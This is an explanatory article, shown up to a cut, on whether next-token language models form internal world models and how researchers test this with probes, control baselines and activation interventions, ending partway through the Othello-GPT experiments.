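# Do Language Models Learn World Models, and Does Access Limit What They Can Do?

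## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Since about 2020, people have disputed two questions about these models. The first is whether a model trained only to predict the next piece of text comes to represent the things and rules the text is about. The second is what people can get out of a model after training, since the same model may fail a question in one wording and answer it in another. Both questions matter when a model gives a wrong answer, because it may lack the information, or nobody may have found a wording that works yet.

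### How a language model works

A model takes in text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of words, each with its own number. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020 around which much of the early argument turned, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. For any passage, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the one that comes next. During training it does this over an enormous body of existing text. An algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that actually followed and nudges the network's numbers so that this token would have scored higher. The quantity that training drives down is the sum, over all positions *t* in the text, of

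−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position *t*. The penalty is zero if the network gave the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. Truth and usefulness do not appear in the formula.

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, and they stay fixed once training ends. The network passes a text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. Activations change with the input, and those in the last layer give the probabilities for the next token. A researcher would look for a representation of a chessboard in the activations, because the position on the board differs from game to game and the parameters do not.

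Software produces text by sampling, which means drawing one token from the probabilities, adding it to the passage and running the network again. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at one, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

A network that has had only this training is a base model. It continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as a quiz sheet would. In post-training, developers train it further to answer questions. They use worked examples, human preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Nearly every model the public uses has been post-trained, but much of the older argument concerns only base models.

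### Three claims under one name

"World model" here means an internal representation that the network uses to make predictions, covering both the state of a domain and how that state changes. The state consists of the facts at a given moment that determine what can happen next, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. People who say that a language model has a world model may be claiming any of three things, and the weaker claims can be true even when the stronger ones are false.

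The weakest claim is that someone can read the state from the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) formalizes this claim. A world W produces data X, which the network turns into activations Z and then into an output Y. Z contains a world model M if some simple function from Z to M gives the same result as a simple description of W. The function must be simple because a complicated enough one could compute the state on its own, which would reveal little about the network. In practice, the function is usually a probe, a small predictor that researchers train to read a chosen fact from the activations.

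Li and colleagues add two conditions to rule out trivial findings. They count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if no such function recovers it from the output. The input condition excludes more than one might expect, because counts of which words occur near each other already encode geography and social relations in a rough linear form. A map found in the activations may therefore have already been in the data.

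A stronger claim is that the network uses the state the researcher has read from its activations. Later layers might ignore the part of the activations that holds the state, and researchers can find out only by intervening, which means deliberately changing the activations. Li and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. Human readers judged the network's reviews to be negative when the experimenters held that unit at zero and positive when they held it at one, so the unit had a causal role. It was still a very small model of the world, since it held only one fact about the reviewer's mood, which could not by itself determine the next character.

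The strongest claim is that the whole is coherent enough to carry over to new tasks. The two weaker claims do little to guarantee this. A representation may work for one kind of input and be missing for another. Li and colleagues call this a local world model and speculate that it is the best we can hope for from general-purpose systems. Their definition of a world model is weaker in one respect than the one used here, because it covers the state but not how actions change it. A network may also mix a world model with rules of thumb that happen to work on familiar inputs.

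Accurate predictions alone don't show that a program has a world model. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a stored table, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

"World model" also refers to a separate component that designers build into some reinforcement learning agents, which act, receive rewards and adjust their behavior. The component predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action, p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), so the agent can try out plans in simulation. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) traces the machine-learning use of the term to Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work on such agents. Designers know where this component is because they built it, whereas the question with a language model is whether anything comparable formed without being designed.

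Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" even among people who build these systems, who apply it to both learned simulators and video generators. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguished language models from reinforcement-learning agents on the grounds that language models do not learn by acting on an environment and getting feedback on the consequences. That is still a fair description of base models, but it no longer fits the models in general use, whose training, as Zhu describes it, starts with next-token prediction and continues with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

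### Form and meaning

Before anyone had looked for a chessboard inside these networks, linguists had argued that there could be little to find. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding is getting from e to i. Because a language model's training data contains expressions but no intents, they argue that no amount of it provides enough signal to learn the relation.

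In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the line and poses as B. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can only repeat something B used to say in response to similarly worded messages. Then a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, but the octopus doesn't know what sticks are. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

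Experiments supported them as well. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had scored well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added altered examples so that individual words no longer gave clues to the answer. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by how much the two overlapped. On sentences chosen so that this shortcut would fail, it did significantly worse than chance.

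Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the widely used phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that a language model stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and that its text is not grounded in any model of the world.

The opposing view is that predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI and one of the three researchers behind the Amazon-review network, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to that token. For example, a passage might say that someone locks a key in a desk drawer and movers carry the desk to the garage, then end with "To get the key, she went to the". Word statistics make many endings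 likely. Only a system that keeps track of the key will reliably predict "garage", and a large body of text contains many such passages, too varied to store one by one.

Bender and Koller rely on the same fact. They write that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply, which it cannot do. They infer that it will fail, whereas Sutskever's side infers that a network trained to predict will find something more compact than a list. Which inference is right depends on how much information about the world text contains. Bender and Koller say that a system which had seen only Java programs could not learn to execute one, but they grant that public Java code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner could in principle pick up meaning from those. They add that its developer would have to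 equip it to recognise the tests. Their opponents would reply that it would learn to recognise them by being trained to predict.

Sutskever's argument also has a gap. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay by a sceptic about scale, points out that a result about prediction in the limit doesn't tell us when a real model gets close enough. It says enthusiasts fill the gap by observing that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. Sutskever has since qualified his view, saying in a second interview with Patel, published in November 2025 as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is compatible with their representing a good deal of the world, but it counts against the strongest of the three claims, the one about carrying over to new tasks.

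The octopus argument predicted behaviour poorly, since current assistants routinely handle questions about sticks and bears. This does not refute Bender and Koller outright, because they limited the argument to systems trained only to predict strings and explicitly exempted models that also learn from labelled data. Their definition of meaning is also one that experiments can only partly test. If meaning is a link to communicative intent, then even a perfect map of a chessboard in a model's activations would not be meaning, and they say the same about neural representations in general. The denial of "any model of the world" in the *Stochastic Parrots* paper is easier to test, because researchers can examine a network's internals.

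### What a failure shows

The dispute about access goes back to the summer of 2020, when outsiders first used GPT-3. On 17 July Gwern, an independent writer on AI, wrote to his fellow early users, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, by another early user, also concludes that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

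Suppose the right answer to a question has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6. At temperature zero the software picks the wrong answer every time, however often the question is repeated. At temperature one it gives the right answer in about four tries out of ten. A commenter on the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* blamed the temperature setting for some widely shared examples of GPT-3's stupidity. The commenter maintained that the model was always wrong at temperature zero, but that drawing several answers and ranking them would have given the right one nearly every time.

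The asymmetry is logical. "The model can do this" means that at least one access method produces the behaviour, so one good demonstration is enough to establish it. An access method is any way of getting behaviour from a trained model, through prompting, sampling, further training, or the software that runs it. "The model cannot do this" is a claim about every access method, including those nobody has thought of, so no finite number of failures can establish it. Unless the search is limited in some way, a defender of the model can always reply that the right prompt hasn't been found yet, and no evidence could refute that.

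Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested one such defence. Critics had complained that GPT-3 gave serious answers to nonsensical questions, and a user called rictic had replied with a prompt that got it to answer such questions with "Yo be real". Davis tried a version of the prompt that also allowed "I don't know" and included three extra examples. GPT-3 then answered "Yo be real" to three meaningful questions, and "I don't know" to five quite easy questions and four harder ones that could be answered from general knowledge. Davis reported every question he had run with that prompt. His results don't refute the logic of Gwern's remark, but they make success with a tailor-made prompt less convincing, because the prompt may have shifted the errors to other questions.

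A correct answer proves that a model knows something only if neither luck nor the prompt could have supplied the answer. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, and someone who rewords a question until the model answers correctly may have put the answer into the wording.

The claim that a model "cannot" do something is scientifically testable only if it specifies how much effort is allowed. For example, another tester could overturn the claim that "no prompt that a skilled tester found in a week, with a hundred samples each, produced a correct proof." Specifying the effort also helps distinguish two things that better access might do, elicitation and capability creation. Elicitation makes a model reliably show an ability it already has. Capability creation gives it an ability that no practical amount of sampling would have drawn from it before. The boundary between them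 depends on how much sampling is practical, so it shifts as computation gets cheaper.

Suppose a model wrongly finishes the sentence about the key with "kitchen". Its activations may contain no information about where the key is, in which case only new training will help, not rewording the question. They may contain the location in a form a probe can read, while the later layers don't use it. Or the model may get the answer right once a prompt tells it to write down where each object is before it finishes the sentence. The wrong word looks the same in all three cases, and more sampling cannot distinguish the first two. Examining the activations can, but this only partly gets around Gwern's asymmetry, because a probe that finds nothing may have been designed to detect the wrong kind of pattern.

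## How can researchers tell what a network represents?

An activation often consists of several thousand unlabeled numbers, so even if the location of the key is encoded there, nobody will find it by reading through them. Researchers train a probe to find it instead, and much of the evidence that language models have world models starts with one. Probes take little compute to train, but their results are easy to misinterpret, so the checks on a probe matter as much as its score.

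### Building a probe

Suppose researchers want to test whether a network represents the fact that a key is in the garage. They write a few thousand short stories in which people hide keys and movers carry furniture, run each story through the network, and save one layer's activation at the last token. They label each activation 1 if the key is in the garage at that point and 0 if it is somewhere else. They know the correct labels because they wrote the stories. They then fit a predictor from activations to labels on most of the pairs and test it on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the fact can be predicted from the activations.

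Researchers need to design the stories carefully. If the word "movers" appears only when the key ends up in the garage, a probe can score perfectly by detecting that word. Testing the probe on held-out stories won't reveal the problem, because they have the same flaw.

The standard probe for a yes-or-no fact is logistic regression:

p(z = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, z is the label, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. Fitting chooses w and b to give the correct labels high probabilities, using the same −log p penalty as pretraining. This is a linear probe, and w is a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the key being in the garage. For a fact with more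 than two possible values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) has a separate row of weights for each value and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

Researchers use linear regression to predict quantities, such as a year of birth, and report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

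A nonlinear probe adds at least one layer between the activation and the answer. With one extra layer, its scores are W₂ g(W₁h), where g sets negative numbers to zero. The extra layer lets the probe combine facts. Suppose one number in the activation is high when the key is in the garage, and another is high when the desk is. A linear probe can't determine from these two numbers whether the key and the desk are in the same place, because the answer is yes both when the two numbers are high and when they are low. A small nonlinear probe can, but then it is hard to say whether the network represented "in the same place" or the probe computed it from two simpler facts.

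Linear probes can also miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two networks that simulate Atari games for reinforcement learning. In a late layer of one of them, a linear probe for the horizontal position of the ball in Breakout had an R² of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.91. A researcher using only the linear probe would have concluded that this layer no longer encoded the ball's position.

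Researchers still mostly prefer linear probes, partly because of the linear representation hypothesis. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes it as the claim that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, represent concepts as directions in activation space. Earlier work had found such directions for sentiment, toxicity and refusing a request. If the hypothesis holds, a linear probe is enough to find a concept, and moving an activation along one direction is enough to change it.

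Lee and colleagues argue that a set of separate directions leaves out how concepts relate to each other. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes give 192 directions, one for each of three possible contents of each of 64 squares. Lee and colleagues matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with a probe that learns one vector per square, one per kind of content, and a rule for combining them, using 57.5% as many parameters. They could also derive the 192 directions from this probe. The directions may therefore be real but also be projections of a more organised structure.

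### When the probe does the work

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8. The score means little unless researchers also know what a probe would score by always guessing the most common label, or by reading something much simpler than the network's activations.

The flexibility of the probe matters too, since a complex enough probe can compute the answer itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) accepts this and argues, as Belinkov describes it, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information an activation holds. This is right about information, but it makes the measurement less interesting. A network can't add information about the story that the text did not contain, so by this standard the raw text is always at least as good as any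 activation. People usually want to know whether the network has put the fact into a form that is easy to use. A simple probe is a rough test of that, because later layers also have to read the activation, and they begin by taking weighted sums of its entries.

Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These tags don't reflect grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

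| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and raised selectivity by 12 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to restrain it, did not reliably help. The linear probe did best, but it still memorised enough to score 71.2% on meaningless labels.

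Pimentel and colleagues argue that control tasks are an odd benchmark for tasks where context matters. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one tag, so the best possible model of the control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, yet the paper's other results pointed the opposite way. Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, contrary to the assumption behind selectivity, because each random tag is determined by the word's identity, which is easier to read from some activations than others. Hewitt and Liang had observed this effect themselves. ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower than the first on real tags (96.6% against 97.2%) but was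 more selective (31.4 against 26.0), which they attributed to word identity being harder to read there.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed a different measure, the length of the shortest code that could convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that must be complex or needs many examples produces a long code even if it is accurate, so code length reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

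For properties of anything larger than a word, the hard part is deciding which shortcut to control for. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one solution. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, all 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. This rules out the position shortcut, but other shortcuts would need their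 own controls.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, says high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is slightly too strong, because high selectivity can only rule out the kind of memorising that the control task requires.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained network with the same design but random parameters. Anything the probe can read there did not come from training. When Hewitt and Liang replaced the part of ELMo that uses context with an untrained version, a linear probe still got 96.3% of parts of speech right, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The trained layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4 against 20.6 for the untrained network, but on accuracy alone it would seem to have learned little or nothing about grammar.

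The raw input is a useful baseline for the same reason. Zhang's probes recovered the paddle's position and the score in Breakout almost perfectly from one simulator's activations, with R² above 0.99, but so did probes on the raw pixels. The ball's horizontal position is better evidence, because a linear probe on the pixels failed to recover it, with an R² of −1.31, while a probe on the simulator's activations reached 0.85.

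A baseline can score too low because its probe is badly fitted. Zhang's untrained network scored about −1.2 on every quantity, even the paddle position, which is visible in the pixels. That looks more like a badly fitted probe than missing information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a milder case, in which an untrained image model's average R² rose from 0.33 with one fixed probe setting to 0.66 after tuning.

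Their main argument is that even an untrained network will pass the probe test if it is wide enough, meaning that its activations contain enough numbers. Each number in a random network's activations is an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input. One such function is useless for finding the key, but a probe can add many of them together, choosing a weight for each. The proof writes the fact to be read as an average over all possible random functions, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A network with d random functions supplies a random sample, and the sample's average comes close to the full average, as in an opinion poll. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The proof requires the fact to be a reasonably smooth function of the input, and the less smooth it is, the more random functions the probe needs. If a network is wide enough, a successful linear probe therefore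 shows only that its activations contain a rich enough mixture of functions.

To separate that from a network organised around the state, Kutluozen and colleagues run the prediction backwards. An ordinary, or forward, probe predicts the state from the activation. Reverse predictivity measures how well a linear function of the state predicts the activation:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

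Here f(x) is the activation for input x, z(x) is the state written as numbers, W and μ are the matrix and constant that best predict the activation from the state, and E is the average over inputs. The numerator is the variation in the activations that the state doesn't explain, and the denominator is their total variation. Suppose an activation has 200 independent numbers that vary equally, and two of them are the state. A forward probe predicts the state perfectly and scores 1, but the reverse score is 2/200, or 0.01, because the state explains only two of the 200 numbers.

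They tried this in a simulation where they knew the true state, which was a point in a square. They scrambled its two coordinates with 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the result to a small network, whose width they varied from 4 to 1,024. With random parameters, the network's forward R² rose to nearly 1 by a width of about 100, so beyond that width they could not use a forward probe to distinguish it from a trained network. Its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. They also trained networks to output the point's coordinates, with a penalty on large parameters, and the reverse R² was 0.99 at the greatest width.

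Networks trained without the penalty also had a perfect forward score, but their reverse R² was only 0.78. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the large weights needed to read a fact from a direction along which activations barely vary. Penalizing large weights pushes the fact into directions along which activations vary a lot. So even a network trained only to report the state can have a reverse R² well below 1.

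Kutluozen and colleagues' tests on real models used image models, not language models. They drew scenes with four people and two animals in known positions and probed DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. Forward R² for the positions was 0.88. Reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same network untrained. Reverse R² could not reach 1, because twelve position coordinates can account for only part of a representation with hundreds of active directions. For one of the two drawing styles, they calculated the highest possible score. DINOv3 reached 35% of it, and the untrained network reached 5%. Training clearly increased how much of the representation the positions accounted for, but they were far from dominating it.

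It isn't obvious that the positions should dominate the representation. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The positions were easier to read from the larger models' representations but took up a smaller share of the space, presumably because those models had more other things to represent. A language model that keeps track of a key also has to keep track of grammar, tone and topic, so a low reverse score for the key would not be surprising.

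A representation can also be accurate but score low because it is curved. Suppose a network stores a compass bearing with perfect precision as a point on a circle. A linear function of the bearing in degrees explains only about 30% of the variation in the point's two coordinates, because the point moves along a circle rather than a straight line. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they treat high scores as necessary for their strict kind of linear representation but not as proof of it.

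### Changing the activation

Probes can read facts that are of no use to the network. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained networks on data in which a property was the same in every example, so it didn't help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the activations. No probe score, forward or reverse, can show whether a network uses a fact, so researchers have to intervene.

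Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by deleting information about it from the model's activations and measuring how much worse the model predicts words. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe, removed the component it read from every activation, and repeated this with new probes trained on what was left. Any deletion does some damage, so they compared the result with deleting an equal amount of random information. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property. According to Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2018, when they used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. The two findings are compatible if probes only sometimes find what a network uses.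 *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tries to make the deletion test more decisive by removing the target information more precisely.

Replacing the fact is more informative than deleting it, because the altered state implies a particular new output. The formula is

h′ = h + (c − v·h) v

where v is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, v·h is the activation's current component along it, and c is the component that the altered state calls for. Researchers often copy c from another input for which that state is true. Suppose the component is 2 in a story where the key is in the garage and −3 in a story where it is in the kitchen. The researchers add −5 times v to the first activation, which leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged, and let the remaining layers run.

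After "To get the key, she went to the", the model should now give "garage" a lower probability and "kitchen" a higher one. Its predictions after "She backed the car out of the" should barely change. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal, so Lee and colleagues compared the moves the network predicted after the change with the legal moves on the altered board.

If the output changes as the new state requires, the component has a causal role and functions as a representation of that fact for the inputs tested. The change has to match the new state because pushing activations hard in almost any direction will disturb a network. Zhang pushed the activations of a game simulator along probe directions and found that harder pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang concluded that the network uses these directions, but the evidence is weak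 because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the simulated ball moved to where the altered activation would put it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe and a model can depend on largely different features even when the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and broke its direction up using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of narrower features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's True or False answer was most sensitive. Deleting these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. When they chose the features on half the data and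 tested on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

The direction of the flips is also a reason for caution. In a sample of 800 statements, deleting shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The features control the answer, but removing them pushed the model towards saying False regardless of whether the statement was true.

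An intervention can also succeed because of a side effect. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) cites a warning by Makelov and colleagues that an intervention may push activations to values that never occur naturally and trigger pathways the network doesn't normally use. Copying the component from a real input reduces the risk, but its combination with the rest of the activation may still be new to the network.

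A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The network may not use the fact, it may hold a second copy that the researchers didn't change, or the probe may have picked the wrong direction. Emneby and colleagues tested the last possibility on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with the prompt "[name] was born in 19". Earlier research had shown that the model has a direction for birth year which affects its answers, so if intervening along a probe's direction had no effect, the probe had picked the wrong one. They copied the component along each direction from a person born in one decade to a person born in another, then measured the squared error between the decade the model predicted and the one it should have moved to. The error was 13.7 without any intervention and still 13.7 with an ordinary least-squares probe, even though that probe had fitted the birth years better than any alternative.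 With ridge regression, which penalises large weights, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direct search for the direction with the greatest effect.

The reason lies in how the probe sets its weights. If one describes activations by their independent directions of variation, the weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the fact / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0. A direction along which activations hardly vary then has a tiny number on the bottom of the fraction, so even a trace of accidental covariance gives it an enormous weight. The probe ends up pointing mostly along faint directions that the network ignores. The penalty keeps the bottom of the fraction from getting that small.

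Testing a probe on held-back data doesn't always reveal that moving along its direction has no effect. In Llama, the least-squares probe did get much worse on new names. But in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested, it predicted held-back cases about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, and moving along its direction still had no effect. The ridge probe's success in the intervention is less surprising because they chose its penalty by how well the intervention worked. Even the best direction removed only about half the error in Llama.

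The fact may also be spread over several directions, so changing one is not enough. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. A probe found spatial information at a key layer in both. Changing a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, the effect was −7.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and changing 16 directions at once produced no selective effect either. BAGEL may not use the information at that layer, or it may hold it in a form that neither the probe nor the 16 directions captured.

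## Do networks trained on game records work out the state of the board?

Board games are convenient for studying world models. Researchers know the exact position after every move, so they can label activations without error, and they can use the rules to check predictions. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a network trained only to predict to keep track of a state.

### Why prediction calls for a state

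Suppose a machine has two hidden states and prints A or B at each step. It prints A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who sees only the symbols starts out thinking both states equally likely, then sees an A. The probability that the machine was in state 1 when it printed the A is

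(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

The machine may have switched states by the next step, so the probability that it is in state 1 is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68. The best forecast for another A is then 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.64, up from 0.55 at the start.

The order of the symbols affects what the observer should believe. After A then B, the observer should give state 1 a probability of 0.40 for the next step. After B then A, it should be 0.51, because the later symbol is better evidence of the machine's current state. A predictor that only counted letters would make the same forecast in both cases and lose accuracy. The observer's belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state, contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

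Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in the activations of small transformers. For any number of hidden states, the belief changes with each symbol x according to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is a row of probabilities, one per hidden state. The entry in row i and column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the table for A has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27), and it changes the belief from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.68, 0.32).

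Two beliefs can give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. One machine that Shai and colleagues describe prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, so the forecast is 50/50. After "10" the forecast is also 50/50, because the observer can't tell which of two places in the cycle the machine has reached. But the symbol after next is certainly 0 following "01" and probably 1 following "10". An observer who treated the two cases alike would predict the next symbol equally well but the one after it less well.

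Some networks read one symbol at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. An earlier theorem implies that, for such a network to predict as well as possible, its memory must contain everything relevant to the whole future of the sequence. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a transformer, which can look back at the earlier text at every step, so Shai and colleagues treated the same claim about transformers as a hypothesis.

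They tested it first on a machine with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the machine's state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this machine, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. After training a transformer on the machine's output, they fitted a linear regression from its last-layer activations, each 64 numbers long, to the correct beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%, and when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so a linear probe could not have extracted it from random parameters alone.

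Another machine printed two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether the first two were equal. An observer of its output can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the machine's state, many of which imply the same forecast for the next bit. The regression failed on each layer alone but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore held information that helps predict later bits but not the next one.

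Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they could not tell whether the network uses these beliefs or how it updates them. The task doesn't require the network to represent the beliefs linearly, since someone else had hand-built a transformer that solves the two-bit problem perfectly without doing so.

In a game where both players see everything, the moves so far determine the position. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief is then the position itself. If they are right about prediction, a network trained on lists of moves should learn to track the board.

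### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which start out filled. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, such as "D3, C5". It leaves out who moved, which discs changed colour and where the squares lie in relation to one another. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the colour of one square can require most of the game's history.

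In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such records. Their team included all three people who proposed the 2025 definition of a world model. The network had eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It started from random parameters and received each square as an arbitrary token. They trained one version on about 80% of 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The next move it rated most probable was illegal 5.17% of the time after training on championship games, 0.01% after training on random games, and 93.29% without training.

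Memorising games could not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that began with one specific move of the four. The illegal-move rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

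| Probe for black, white or empty | Untrained network (%) | Championship games (%) | Random games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

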